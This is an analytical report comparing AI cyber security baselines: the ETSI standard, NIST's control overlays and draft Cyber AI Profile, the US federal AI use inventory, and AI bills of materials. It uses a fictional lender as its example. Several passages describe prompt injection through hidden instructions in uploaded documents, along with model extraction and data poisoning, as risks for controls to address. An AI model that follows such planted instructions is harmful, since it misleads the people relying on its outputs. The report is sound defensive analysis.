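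**Testing (5.2.5).** Developers must test everything they release as part of a security assessment, and operators must test again before deployment. Both should use independent testers with relevant skills. The standard doesn't specify which tests to run or set a pass mark, so the lender could deploy its assistant and truthfully say it had tested the system, even though the assistant failed half of the tests that used hidden instructions.

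**Logging (5.4.2).** Operators must log what the system and its users do, to help with investigations and repairs. The standard recommends analysing the logs for signs of an attack or a gradual change in behaviour but does not require it, so an operator could meet the requirement without reading the logs until something goes wrong.

**Disposal (5.5.1).** An organisation that retires a model or system must involve the data custodians and securely delete the relevant data and configuration details. When it transfers ownership of training data or a model, it must also dispose of them securely, because security problems can move from one system to another. The standard applies the same requirement to shared ownership, which makes little sense because an organisation that shares a model will usually want to keep its copy.

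### How firm the minimum is

An assessor can answer yes or no to some of these requirements, such as whether an operator has published a policy for reporting vulnerabilities (5.2.2-4). Much the same is true of the requirement on hashes. Many others depend on how the assessor interprets an adjective. The inventory has to be "comprehensive", the assessment before a new project "thorough", and the protection of confidential training data or weights "proportionate". The lender's first list of ten assets looked comprehensive to the three people who wrote it. An assessor using the standard would have had no obvious reason to reject the list, so the nightly job would have stayed off it.

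One requirement, by contrast, is too absolute. Developers and operators must ensure that their systems are designed and built to withstand adversarial attacks (5.1.2-2), with no qualification. If that means every attack, no assistant that reads strangers' documents can comply, because no known defence stops prompt injection completely. ETSI states that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite the controls (5.1.3-4). Assessors therefore have to read "withstand" as something like "withstand reasonably well", which is also vague.

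Provision 5.1.3-1.3 is harder to reconcile with the idea of a minimum. Operators must apply controls to the risks they have identified, but they may take cost and their own risk tolerance into account. The lender draws the line at a score of 8, and a competitor with identical systems could draw it at 9. The competitor would then leave untreated the risks from hidden instructions (an expected cost of £300,000 a year), false training records and unreviewed changes to the approval threshold. On a plain reading, it would still comply with the provision as fully as the lender does.

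The provision does limited damage because it covers only the controls that follow from an operator's own risk analysis. It doesn't excuse anyone from keeping an inventory, testing or logging. Most companies already manage risk this way. But a company's risk tolerance reflects what it can bear, and some of the harm from a bad AI system falls on other people. If a thief steals the bank statements of the lender's applicants, the applicants are harmed even if the loss is within the lender's risk tolerance.

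The standard has no levels like those in NIST's baselines, so the same 72 provisions apply to the policy search tool and the collections agent. How strictly they apply to each system depends on words such as "proportionate", which each organisation interprets for itself.

There is a decent case for keeping the requirements general. Cyber Essentials can demand fixes within 14 days because laptops and firewalls are much alike everywhere. The same deadline might be too lax for an agent that moves money and pointless for a forecasting model with no internet connection. Figures and named techniques also go out of date quickly, as Microsoft's list of attacks did. ETSI chose a list that everyone can apply, so it specifies which subjects an organisation has to deal with but gives little detail on how well. That is still useful to an organisation that has never thought about poisoned data or retired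 models, but less so to a customer who wants to know whether a supplier is secure.

### The guide and the conformance document

Companion documents help readers interpret the standard's six pages, and the ETSI guide supplies a good deal of detail. For the chatbot, it suggests fixing critical vulnerabilities within 48 hours, moderate ones within 14 days and minor ones within 30. It recommends at least a month's notice before a model update. It also shows how tolerance for risk might vary in practice, by rating hidden instructions as a high risk for a recruitment chatbot and a low risk for one that summarises internal documents.

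The guide's four scenarios serve as a substitute for levels because they call for different amounts of work, but they differ mainly in the kind of system and the size of the organisation. The small developer can often make do with a checklist or a wiki page, and some measures do not apply to it. One version of that scenario is a law firm that combines an open model with its confidential casework, where a leak could ruin clients even if the firm is small.

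The guide does not make these adjectives testable. ETSI published it in May 2025 as a technical report to accompany the earlier technical specification. It contains no requirements, and its examples are explicitly not exhaustive, so a company that repairs critical flaws after 90 days has not broken any rule in it. It defines "regularly" as a frequency that depends on the risk, anywhere from continuously to once a year. According to the guide, readers can use it to develop a test plan, but methods for verifying conformity are outside its scope.

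The European Standard cites another document, TS 104 216, as guidance on how to evaluate AI systems against its provisions. If TS 104 216 specified what evidence shows that an inventory is comprehensive, it would answer much of the criticism. However, *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, a January 2026 article by techUK, the trade association for British technology companies, described it as still in development. There is no clear sign that it has been published since. *TC SAI*, the web page of the responsible ETSI committee, featured four documents in July 2026 and TS 104 216 was not among them, but such a short list is weak evidence.

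In January 2026 ETSI (2026) announced a related document, TS 104 008, which describes a method for checking continuously and automatically whether an AI system complies with its requirements, in place of occasional audits. It covers quality, safety, transparency and governance as well as security. Such a method can detect that a company's inventory is out of date, but someone still has to decide what a complete one would contain. In June ETSI (2026) released TS 104 033, a separate security baseline for the computing platforms on which models are trained and run.

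ETSI also promised a technical report, TR 104 159, that would apply the standard to generative AI and be more prescriptive where necessary. The report is probably the document on preventing harm from generative AI, one of four on the committee's page. The planned topics included deepfakes, misinformation and copyright. These mostly concern what people do with a model, so they would not help an assessor judge the lender's inventory.

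### Adoption in 2026

National standards bodies published the ETSI standard quickly. The Estonian edition took effect on 31 December 2025 and is free to download. Slovenia published the ETSI text on 6 January 2026, and Serbia, which is outside the EU, published its edition on 31 March. The adoption of a European Standard obliges these bodies to do this, so the dates are not evidence that any company has changed how it secures its AI systems, and public evidence of such changes is scarce.

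If companies adopt the standard, it will probably be because their customers ask for it. The AI Standards Hub, a British initiative that follows standards for AI, expects organisations to refer to it in procurement, supplier requirements and audits. The standard could also spread through supply chains, because an organisation that works with an outside provider must carry out due diligence and should ensure that the provider follows the standard too (5.1.2-7). The guide advises a company with a chatbot to ask its cloud and model providers for evidence. Without a published conformance test, though, each provider can decide what evidence to send, and a small customer like the lender lacks the bargaining power to object.

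The UK government has not yet updated its code to match the European Standard based on it. In the press release for the code, *World-leading AI cyber security standard to protect digital economy*, ministers promised to update it to mirror whatever ETSI produced. The code's web page (UK government, 2025) repeats the promise, but in May 2026 it still listed no update since publication. The delay is harmless so far because the two texts are nearly the same. A British company that wants to cite a baseline in a contract would still do better to name the European Standard and its version number.

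## The US approach: adapting a general control catalogue to AI

In the United States, NIST is adapting SP 800-53, the catalogue of controls that federal agencies already use for all their computer systems, rather than writing a short new list for AI as ETSI did. The catalogue has about a thousand entries, from locks on server rooms to encryption keys. Some entries are enhancements, which make another control stricter or more specific. Every entry has a code. For example, AC-6 is the sixth control in the access control family, and SC-7(10) is the tenth enhancement to control SC-7.

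### From a rating to a list

An agency's starting list of controls for a system depends on the system's worst rating for a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. FIPS 199, the federal rating standard, defines a low rating as a limited adverse effect on the agency or on individuals, moderate as a serious one, and high as a severe or catastrophic one. The lists, published in SP 800-53B, have about 150 entries for low, 290 for moderate and 370 for high, counting enhancements.

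Suppose a federal agency that lends money to farmers runs a scoring model like the fictional lender's. A leak of its loan records would seriously harm applicants by exposing their incomes and debts, so confidentiality rates moderate. Tampering with the model could cause weeks of wrongful refusals, although the agency could reverse them later, so integrity also rates moderate. If the model stopped working, loan officers could assess applications by hand, so availability rates low. The system as a whole rates moderate, and the agency starts from about 290 entries.

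The agency then tailors the list. For example, the moderate list requires an alternate site for running the system if the main one fails. This requirement mainly protects availability, so the agency has a good case for dropping it. Many controls also leave a number or frequency that the agency must set, such as how often to scan for vulnerabilities.

The rating measures how much harm a failure could do, but not how an attacker might cause it. An assistant that reads farmers' documents would probably rate moderate too, so it would start from the same list of controls as an ordinary database of loan files. But a stranger can give the assistant instructions by uploading a payslip that contains them, which would not work on the database. The agency would have to work out for itself what the general controls mean for the assistant.

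### Overlays for five uses of AI

An overlay does this tailoring in advance for one kind of system. It can add controls to a baseline or remove them, set values that the controls leave open, and explain what a control means in a particular setting. Experts can agree on these adjustments once, so each agency has less tailoring to do.

NIST proposed a set of overlays for AI in a concept paper on 14 August 2025. The project's web page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, lists five use cases:

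- adapting and using generative AI, such as an assistant built on a language model
- using and fine-tuning predictive AI
- using a single agent
- using several agents that work together
- developing AI systems

An organisation with several kinds of AI can combine overlays. The lender would need the generative overlay for its document assistant and the predictive overlay for its scoring model, since NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* gives credit underwriting as an example of predictive AI.

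NIST argues for reusing the catalogue on the grounds that the security of an AI system depends heavily on the IT it runs on, and that many organisations have already implemented SP 800-53 and know how to check that its controls work. NIST expects the controls for AI to be largely similar to those for any other software.

In January 2026 NIST published an annotated outline of the predictive overlay and the method behind it. NIST (2026) matches the attacks in its taxonomy of adversarial machine learning to controls in the catalogue, identifies the controls that an organisation should already have, and then tailors the selection to the use case. The outline assumes that the AI system rates moderate and that the organisation has implemented the entire moderate list. NIST asked reviewers to suggest alternatives to this assumption. The assumption suits a federal agency, but a firm as small as the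 lender would have to deal with about 290 entries before it could make much use of the overlay as intended.

### What the overlay adds to the general text

The outline centres on two example systems, one that predicts from sensor data when machines will need maintenance and one that screens job candidates' CVs. NIST develops 11 controls in some detail and names 48 more that it may include. These range from recording where components came from to automatic voltage control for the power supply, which suggests that NIST had not yet decided what is specific to AI.

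The table compares four of the 11 with the general catalogue, and adds the component inventory, CM-8.

| Control | General requirement, in short | What the outline adds |
|---|---|---|
| AC-6, least privilege | Give users and their programs only the access that their tasks require | Covers models, training pipelines and agents as well; suggests giving automated services their own identities and limiting service accounts to specific datasets and model files |
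| CM-2, baseline configuration | Keep a current, controlled record of how the system is set up | Extends the record to machine-learning libraries, data pipelines and the model's configuration |
| RA-5, vulnerability scanning | Scan as often as the organisation decides | Fills in the blank: at deployment, after significant changes to the model or pipeline, and at intervals based on risk |
| SC-7(10), preventing exfiltration | Stop information from leaving the system without permission, and test for leaks | Covers leaks of the model or its training data through normal use; suggests testing whether planted data make the model reveal more |
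| CM-8, component inventory | Keep an accurate list of all the system's components | Nothing |

The additions to AC-6 could have helped the lender find its unlisted nightly job sooner. If the job had needed its own account with access to named datasets, the person who approved the account might have noticed that the job wrote to future training data.

SC-7(10) changes the most in meaning. Security staff would usually read it as a rule about files leaving a network. The outline extends it to what an attacker can learn by using a deployed model, as in model extraction and membership inference, but gives no method for stopping such leaks.

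The outline's addition to SI-3(8), a control on detecting unauthorised commands, would be a mistake if an agency applied it to language models. It recommends checking incoming data for system commands, much as software identifies SQL injection. That can work for sensor readings, which have a fixed format, but CVs are free text, and a language model that screens them is open to hidden instructions like those in David C's example. The outline is about predictive AI, so NIST may deal with this in the generative overlay, but an agency could easily build its CV screener with either kind of AI.

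None of the 11 entries rewords a requirement. Ten only add to the discussion, the explanatory text under each control, and RA-5 also fills in a blank. Six of the 11 controls are not on the moderate list, so an agency that adopted the overlay would take on new duties for those. The other five entries, including AC-6, CM-2 and RA-5, would mostly clarify duties it already had.

Neither the 11 worked controls nor the 48 candidates include CM-8, the control for component inventories, which is surprising because so much else depends on the inventory. CM-8 is on all three federal lists, so an agency has to keep an inventory anyway, but the outline gives no guidance on whether a dataset, a prompt or a set of weights counts as a component. The closest substitute is CM-2, since a good configuration record would name many of the same items. NIST describes its selection as incomplete, so it could still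 add CM-8.

### The draft Cyber AI Profile

NIST has a second project for organisations that focus on results rather than individual controls. NIST's voluntary Cybersecurity Framework lists 106 outcomes under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. One outcome is that the organisation maintains inventories of its hardware. A profile is a set of comments on these outcomes for one sector or technology.

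In their December 2025 draft of a profile for AI, Megas and colleagues comment on each outcome for three focus areas: Secure (protecting AI systems), Defend (using AI for cyber defence) and Thwart (withstanding attackers who use AI). They also rate each outcome's priority separately in each area as 1 (high), 2 (moderate) or 3 ("foundational"). Foundational is the lowest level, but they add that it does not mean low priority. They call the rating process subjective and expect organisations to adjust the results.

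The draft asks the following of asset management in the Secure area.

| Outcome | Priority | What the draft adds for AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of hardware | 3 | Nothing |
| Inventory of software, services and systems | 2 | A warning that AI built into purchased products can be hard to identify |
| Map of network traffic and data flows | 1 | Separate traffic from people, automated processes, AI tools and outside sources; track traffic around model registries and dataset sources |
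| Inventory of suppliers' services | 2 | Nothing, because the methods stay the same |
| Ranking of assets by importance | 2 | New classifications for AI systems |
| Inventory of data | 1 | Record where datasets came from and how training code transforms them |
| Management of assets throughout their lives | 1 | Maintain data quality so that bad data do not spread |

These priorities are sensible. Companies already know how to inventory servers, and the draft rates data and data flows highest, which is where AI differs most from other software. A record of each training dataset's source would have led the lender to the nightly job. Sorting network traffic by type would have helped less, because the job would have looked like any other automated process.

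The draft does cite CM-8, as a reference for the hardware and software inventories. It also lists what AI inventories should include, which the overlay outline does not: models, programming interfaces, keys, agents and data, with their connections and permissions. However, this list is in the Defend column, while the Secure column for the same outcome states that "standard cybersecurity practices apply". A company that doesn't use AI for cyber defence has little reason to read the Defend column, so it could miss the most useful sentence on what to list. The placement is probably a drafting mistake and is easy to correct.

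### More than 1,400 comments

The draft was open for comment until 30 January 2026, and NIST held a workshop on it that month. NIST received more than 1,400 comments in all. Workshop participants supported the project. They wanted more examples and help with implementation, especially for small or overwhelmed organisations, but they also asked NIST not to be too specific, because detailed guidance would soon be out of date.

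NIST held three online working sessions in April and May. Before the sessions, it set out its preferred responses as proposals for discussion.

The priority ratings drew many of the complaints. Commenters found the definitions and the method unclear, and asked what it meant when one outcome had different ratings in different focus areas. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) for the session on 28 April favours dropping the ratings, because priorities differ between a hospital and a shop, and ratings could conflict with those in other profiles or become dated as AI changes. A security manager might also struggle to get money for something that NIST had rated 3. These are good reasons, but dropping the ratings would hurt the small organisations that asked for help, because they would have 106 outcomes and no suggestion of where to begin.

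Commenters also objected to the phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply", which NIST used where AI makes no material difference. For example, NIST says encrypting model weights is no different from encrypting other stored data. Critics replied that nobody agrees on what is standard, and that the phrase can hide risks such as theft of weights and attacks through prompts. NIST now prefers to write that it identified no AI-specific considerations for the cybersecurity programme. The new wording is more accurate, but it leaves out a more ambitious suggestion from the comments, which was to agree on minimum standards for areas such as monitoring data, records of configuration and provenance, agents' privileges and tests after recovery, and so move the profile closer to a real baseline.

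Many commenters wanted more on agents, and some asked for a separate section. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) for 5 May proposes adding material on agents only to the outcomes where they matter most. NIST worries that a separate section would be harder to apply together with the rest, and that mentioning agents everywhere would crowd out other kinds of AI. The essay proposes the same treatment for zero trust, a security approach in which no user, device or program is trusted by default.

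Commenters also wanted to know which duties belong to developers, deployers and users, disagreed over whether the profile should mention AI bills of materials, and disliked working with long tables in a PDF. In its *Discussion Essay* (2026) for 12 May, NIST proposes to name the relevant roles for each outcome and to publish a spreadsheet alongside the final PDF. The spreadsheet would be a modest improvement, letting a company hide the rows and columns it doesn't need. Naming roles could also help settle the question ETSI's definitions leave open for the lender, which rents a model and writes its own prompt.

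### Renamed and unfinished

On 20 October 2026 NIST renamed the overlay project from Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) to Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS). It did so because an executive order of 29 September, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". The Cyber AI Profile is now the Cyber SI Profile on its web page.

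The renaming leaves the controls unchanged. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than any human, but the new usage also covers a program that sorts CVs. NIST's web pages use the new names and its earlier drafts keep the old ones, so anyone looking for this material has to search for both.

Neither project has made much public progress since January. NIST planned to release drafts of the overlay method and the predictive overlay by the end of June 2026. According to its 5 May slides, *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026), NIST was still drafting both. On 2 December, the most recent draft on the project page was still the January outline. Under the January plan, volumes on generative AI, developers and agents come later, and NIST expects to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources.

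NIST has also yet to publish the next version of the profile, which it calls the initial public draft. In mid-November, more than nine months after the comment period closed, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* page still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments". NIST held its first workshop on the profile in April 2025, but the report on it, by Megas, Patrick and Snyder (2026), *Workshop Summary Report for “Cyber AI Profile” Hybrid Workshop #1*, did not come out until August 2026.

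### Is the known catalogue worth the wait?

The best reason to reuse SP 800-53 is that agencies can already check its controls. A companion guide, SP 800-53A, sets out what an assessor should examine, whom to interview and what to test for each control. ETSI's standard has no published equivalent of this guide. Agencies also have staff who know the catalogue. Many of the controls that protect an AI system, such as those on accounts and backups, need little or no change.

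This advantage is smaller for the AI-specific parts. The assessment procedures follow the wording of the requirements, but the January outline puts almost all of its new material in the discussion. An assessor could therefore follow the CM-2 procedure correctly without ever asking about a model's settings. NIST could avoid this by changing some of the requirements or by writing extra assessment steps for the overlays.

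Size is a more serious problem outside the federal government. Large companies may already use the catalogue, and the Defense Department's requirements for contractors draw on it, but a small firm would find it very hard to implement the moderate list just to reach the guidance on AI. Such a firm could borrow ideas from the outline, such as giving each automated process its own account, but it would do better to take its minimum controls from ETSI's 72 provisions, even though they are vaguer.

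The delay is less serious than it looks. The European Standard took 19 months from the start of the British consultation to its adoption. NIST's overlay project had been running for just under 16 months at the start of December 2026, and it is meant to produce much more detailed guidance. In the meantime, agencies must protect federal AI systems with the ordinary baselines, although they have no agreed interpretation of those baselines for AI.

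The order of publication is harder to defend. NIST is starting with predictive models, the most familiar kind of AI. Its overlays for agents come last in the planned series, although NIST itself describes agents as spreading rapidly and bringing distinct risks. Starting with the easier case is a reasonable way to test a method, but an agency that deploys an agent in early 2027 will probably have to tailor the controls itself, and it will need the most help with the ones NIST has not yet covered.

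## The US federal inventory of AI uses

US agencies must publish what they use AI for. Their inventory lists purposes, such as translating interviews or scoring scholarship essays, but includes much less about the models and data behind them. It matters for controls because agencies must apply a set of minimum practices to any use they label "high-impact".

### From a 2020 order to an annual duty

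US federal agencies have had to inventory their uses of AI since Executive Order 13960, which President Trump issued in December 2020. Congress wrote the requirement into law in the Advancing American AI Act, part of the defence authorisation act for 2023, and the Biden administration added questions about risks to people's rights and safety. The current rules are in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) known as M-25-21. It replaced a Biden-era memorandum in April 2025 but kept the inventory, which agencies must update and publish at least once a year.

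The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found gaps and errors in the early inventories from fiscal year 2022. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), 20 agencies listed about 1,200 uses, but only five gave complete information for every entry. Some inventories did not show whether a system was running or still planned, and two included software that the agencies later decided was not AI. GAO told 15 agencies to correct their lists.

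Some of those faults have since been fixed. OMB now sets the same fields for all agencies and requires a machine-readable file. GAO also told the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to verify its entries and has since closed that recommendation as implemented. In February 2026, GAO found the required information in the department's latest inventory, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain*. The Small Business Administration (SBA) published no inventory for 2021 to 2024 and released its first, which lists seven uses, in March 2026, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*.

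### What an entry holds

OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* has 23 fields for an ordinary entry, though not every use requires all of them. An agency names the use, describes the problem and the AI's outputs, and gives the stage of development, the start date and any vendor. It also describes the training data and states whether the use involves personal information and whether the system has an authorisation to operate, the formal approval that federal security rules require.

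Agencies must include AI that they are still developing or buying, and AI that they have stopped using since the previous inventory. The Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and national security systems at other agencies are exempt. The Defense Department alone counted 378 uses as of February 2026, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* report of October 2026. Basic and applied research is also exempt, unless it is meant to produce an application for the agency's own use, already influences decisions about individuals or has approval to move into operation.

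Agencies can withhold an entry from the public version where the law allows it, but not to avoid embarrassment. However, EconoTimes reports that an earlier audit by the DHS inspector general found 66 uses that the department had left out of its public list without a formal justification.

OMB considers it impractical to require a separate entry for every off-the-shelf product, so it lists 20 common uses, such as transcribing meetings and booking travel, that an agency can certify in bulk on one form unless a use is high-impact. Bulk certification is sensible for travel bookings, but the list also includes generating code, managing security controls and searching agency information with a retrieval system. A security team would want to know where each of those runs and what it can reach. An OMB official said that more than three quarters of the largest agencies had given a major chatbot to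 at least 10,000 employees, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

### The high-impact label and its deadline

Vought defines AI as high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on areas such as civil rights, access to credit, health or critical infrastructure. The memorandum also lists 15 categories of use that OMB presumes to be high-impact, including medical diagnosis, federal hiring and loan decisions. An agency can conclude that a use in one of these categories does not meet the definition if an official explains why in writing.

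Agencies must apply seven minimum practices to AI with this label, which Vought calls "an initial baseline". They must test the AI before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it, train the staff who operate it and provide human oversight. Where appropriate, they must also offer appeals and collect feedback. These practices mainly address whether decisions are correct and fair. Monitoring has to cover the security of the AI's functions, and the memorandum treats deliberate manipulation of an AI as a risk. However, its definition of AI risk excludes the security of training data and inputs, and the ordinary security authorisation remains a separate process.

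Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these practices for each high-impact use or safely stop using it. An agency's chief AI officer can exempt small, short pilots by certifying them, and can waive individual practices. FedScoop reporters contacted 28 agencies for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) had filled in the safeguard fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses and retired four others or moved them back to development. The Labor Department said it had paused or ended every use that fell short. Justice, DHS and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had posted no update.

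Some agencies removed the high-impact label instead. The Environmental Protection Agency took it off a records management system, and the Energy Department took it off its only two deployed high-impact uses, both Microsoft Copilot products at one laboratory. These may be honest corrections, since an office assistant was an odd fit for the label, although the timing looks bad.

Parts of the July DHS update are harder to defend. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers*, the border agency downgraded an identity app for travellers without giving a reason and deleted what it had written about safeguards. The immigration enforcement agency moved a licence-plate reader back to pilot status, which can exempt it from the practices, although it had been operating since September 2025. The department did explain one other downgrade, and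 it raised an airport screening tool to high-impact.

Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about safeguards. Agencies such as DHS have since filled in many of the blanks. Where a field is still blank, the safeguard may exist, but an outsider cannot tell whether the agency ran a test without recording it or never ran it.

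### What the 2025 numbers measure

OMB's combined inventory for 2025 contains 3,611 uses from 56 agencies, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*. Brookings found individual uses at only 41 agencies, so the other 15 presumably had none to report. Agencies have deployed or are piloting 1,818 of the uses, about half, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Agencies labelled 445 uses high-impact, 215 of them at the VA. Another 110 fell into a category presumed to be high-impact, but agencies judged that these uses did not meet the definition.

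News reports put the growth since 2024 at either 70% or 105%, depending on which 2024 total they start from. The Biden administration's first list, from December 2024, had about 1,700 uses, which gives the 105% figure. Several agencies were late, and FedScoop later found 2,133 uses in the updated version, which gives the 70% figure.

| Comparison | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| First list for 2024 | 1,757 | 3,611 | 105% |
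| Updated list for 2024 | 2,133 | 3,611 | 69% |
| Updated list, without NASA | 2,115 | 3,186 | 51% |

The lower of the two published figures, 69%, is better because the higher one counts AI uses that were reported late as new, but even 69% is too high as a measure of use. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, yet a spokeswoman told FedScoop that neither its strategy nor its actual use had changed much. NASA had started to report research and development uses after changes to the requirements and feedback on its 2024 list. It had been one of the two agencies with the most entries in GAO's count for 2022, so its total fell sharply and recovered within a few years, and its use of AI is unlikely to have followed the same pattern.

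The counting rules also affect the proportion of risky uses. Brookings reports that the proportion fell from 16.5% in 2024, when the label was "rights-impacting" or "safety-impacting", to 12.3% in 2025, although the number of such uses rose from 351 to 445. NASA labels only one of its 425 entries high-impact, and without NASA the 2025 proportion would be 13.9%.

Some agencies do not give their AI uses a permanent identifier, so Brookings matched entries between the two years by agency and name, and could match just over 1,000. Of the matched uses that agencies had flagged in 2024, 85% kept an equivalent label. Thirty-two lost the label, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department, and eight other uses gained it. For more than half of the uses that lost the label, the agency's reason was that the AI was not a principal basis for any decision.

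### The dispute over "a principal basis"

Valerie Wirtschafter, who analysed the inventory for Brookings, told FedScoop that the test is "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, said it can be very hard to tell whether an AI is a principal basis for a decision, because most such systems inform a person who then decides. Friedler thinks it would be much easier to ask whether the AI plays any part in the decision.

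FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'* found two high-impact uses among nearly 450 HHS entries, compared with 59% of entries at the VA and 36% at Justice. One use that HHS no longer labels high-impact is a tool that reads reports about the safety of children who have left the department's care. The 2024 entry said the tool would also recommend which reports to handle first. The similar 2025 entry does not mention priorities, and HHS says it left off the label because the tool only extracts facts and checks that forms are complete. The decision is defensible if that is all the tool does, but the public cannot tell whether HHS changed the tool or only the description.

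The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, has given the fullest official defence of the narrow reading. In August 2026 it told agencies that most AI for evaluating job applicants is not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). OPM argues that when an official independently reviews the data and the reasoning before adopting the AI's work, that review provides the justification for the decision. It added that some agencies had been too cautious, and that labelling a use high-impact doesn't prohibit it. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, welcomed the clear instructions but objected that an AI's summary or recommendation can strongly influence who gets a job.

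OPM's argument holds only if the official actually does the review. The farm-loan agency in the previous section uses an assistant to extract incomes from uploaded documents. Officially, a loan officer checks each figure and makes the decision, so the agency could leave the assistant unlabelled, much as HHS did with its tool. But an applicant's hidden instructions succeed when a busy officer trusts the summary without checking it. The assistant can therefore become a principal basis for loan decisions with no change to the software or its inventory entry.

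The memorandum doesn't resolve this. Vought acknowledges that AI can create risk even when it "merely informs" a decision, and that a use can be high-impact despite human oversight. But the categories presumed to be high-impact cover only AI that serves as a principal basis for a decision, so the same phrase determines both whether the presumption applies and whether an agency can rebut it. Using Friedler's question would cover the uses this leaves out, but it would also bring in many trivial tools. An easier improvement would be to ask agencies for evidence of the review, such as how often officials change or reject the AI's output.

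### A list of uses is not a list of assets

The OMB inventory has no field for a model's version, where its data are stored, the libraries it depends on or the keys it holds. If the farm-loan agency filled in every field for its scoring model, the entry would contain the model's purpose, its output, its start date, a description of the past loans in its training data and the name of the authorised system it belongs to. If someone then discovered malicious code in one version of a popular machine-learning library, the agency could not tell from the entry whether it had installed that version.

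The inventory helps with some questions about suppliers. After a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, the Trump administration ordered agencies to stop using the company's software. An official looking for its Claude models could have started with the 25 uses that Government Executive found, but would have missed a great deal because most entries lack details about how the agency obtained or built the AI. A contractor's product may also run on Claude under another name, and the bulk certifications have no individual entries to search.

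Uses and assets also don't match one to one. Government Executive found 102 uses that involve some version of Microsoft's Copilot, so a single flaw in Copilot could affect all of them. The fictional lender's document assistant is one use, but it depends on five assets from the first list alone. The kind of asset inventory ETSI requires would record each of these assets and its connections. An AI bill of materials can hold the same information in a form that software can search.

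The inventory reasonably leaves out software versions and data locations, since it exists to inform the public and help agencies manage their AI, and publishing those details would help attackers. Under the memorandum, chief AI officers must also ensure that custom code and the data for developing AI appear in the agency's code and data inventories, and CM-8 already requires a list of each system's components. Agencies need a link between these lists. A permanent identifier for each use, copied into a confidential asset inventory, would let a security team trace a vulnerable library to the loan decisions it might affect.

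### Finding AI that nobody has registered

Both kinds of inventory depend on someone reporting the AI. An employee who pastes bank statements into a free chatbot is unlikely to report it, and a manager may not notice that a supplier has added an AI feature to an old product. Organisations have four common ways to look for unreported AI.

| Method | What staff do | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Network records | Compare the addresses that work devices contact with a list of known AI services | Personal phones, models that run on a laptop, AI features inside approved products |
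| Spending records | Search contracts, invoices and card payments for AI suppliers | Free accounts, features that arrive at no extra cost, tools that contractors pay for |
| Cloud scans | List the models, endpoints and AI services in the organisation's cloud accounts | Accounts the scanner cannot enter, outside websites, the purpose of whatever turns up |
| Staff surveys | Ask people which tools they use and what for | People who fear punishment or don't know a feature is AI, automated jobs that nobody thinks about |

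Surveys and contracts are better for finding uses and scans for finding assets, so an organisation that wants to list both needs more than one method. Spending records are a good place to start because the finance department already has them. People answer surveys more honestly if the organisation promises not to punish them for what they report, at least the first time.

None of the four would likely have found the lender's nightly job. It contains no AI, costs nothing extra and runs between two internal databases. A cloud scan might have listed it, but only among hundreds of other scheduled tasks.

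An agency's inventory cannot show how much is missing from it, so public evidence of unregistered federal AI use comes mostly from individual cases. Brookings notes that the inventories leave out any AI brought into agencies by the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting team set up in 2025. In September 2026, the SBA's inspector general reported that a pilot for detecting fraud in pandemic loans was missing from the agency's inventory, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). SBA managers said the pilot was not high-impact, although the model could flag loans as fraudulent. The inspector general disagreed, with good reason, since OMB presumes that AI used to detect fraud against government services is high-impact.

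Anyone checking spending records could probably have found that pilot. In January 2026 the SBA signed a $300,000 contract with the data company Palantir for a project that federal documents called a "Fraud Prevention Pilot and Bootcamp", which appears to be the same one. The SBA signed the contract after the December deadline for reporting 2025 uses to OMB, so it may have left the pilot out more because of the annual timetable than to conceal it. However, the SBA did not publish its list until March.

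Inventory entries can also be wrong. DHS listed a translation tool for immigration interviews as in development, then disclosed in its July 2026 update that the tool had been in use since June 2025. Comparing the inventory with new contracts and network records each month would catch many such errors within weeks.

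## AI bills of materials and what 97,940 of them contain

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a program, with their versions, licences and dependencies. Security teams use it mainly to check whether a newly found flaw in a component affects them. A much-cited example is Log4Shell, a flaw in a common logging library that became public in December 2021. *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (Zhang, Lyu and Habibi Gharakheili, 2026) reports that the flaw was hidden among the dependencies of more than 10 million software projects. Companies with SBOMs could search them for the library's name, while others had to inspect each program or ask its supplier.

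An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) extends the list of software components to models and datasets, so it is one way to keep the asset inventory that ETSI requires.

### What an AIBOM adds

Two AI systems can run identical code and behave differently because their models were trained on different data. An SBOM would list the same libraries for both, even if an attacker had poisoned one system's training data. An AIBOM can also record the model the developer started from, the training datasets and settings, and the finished model's known limitations.

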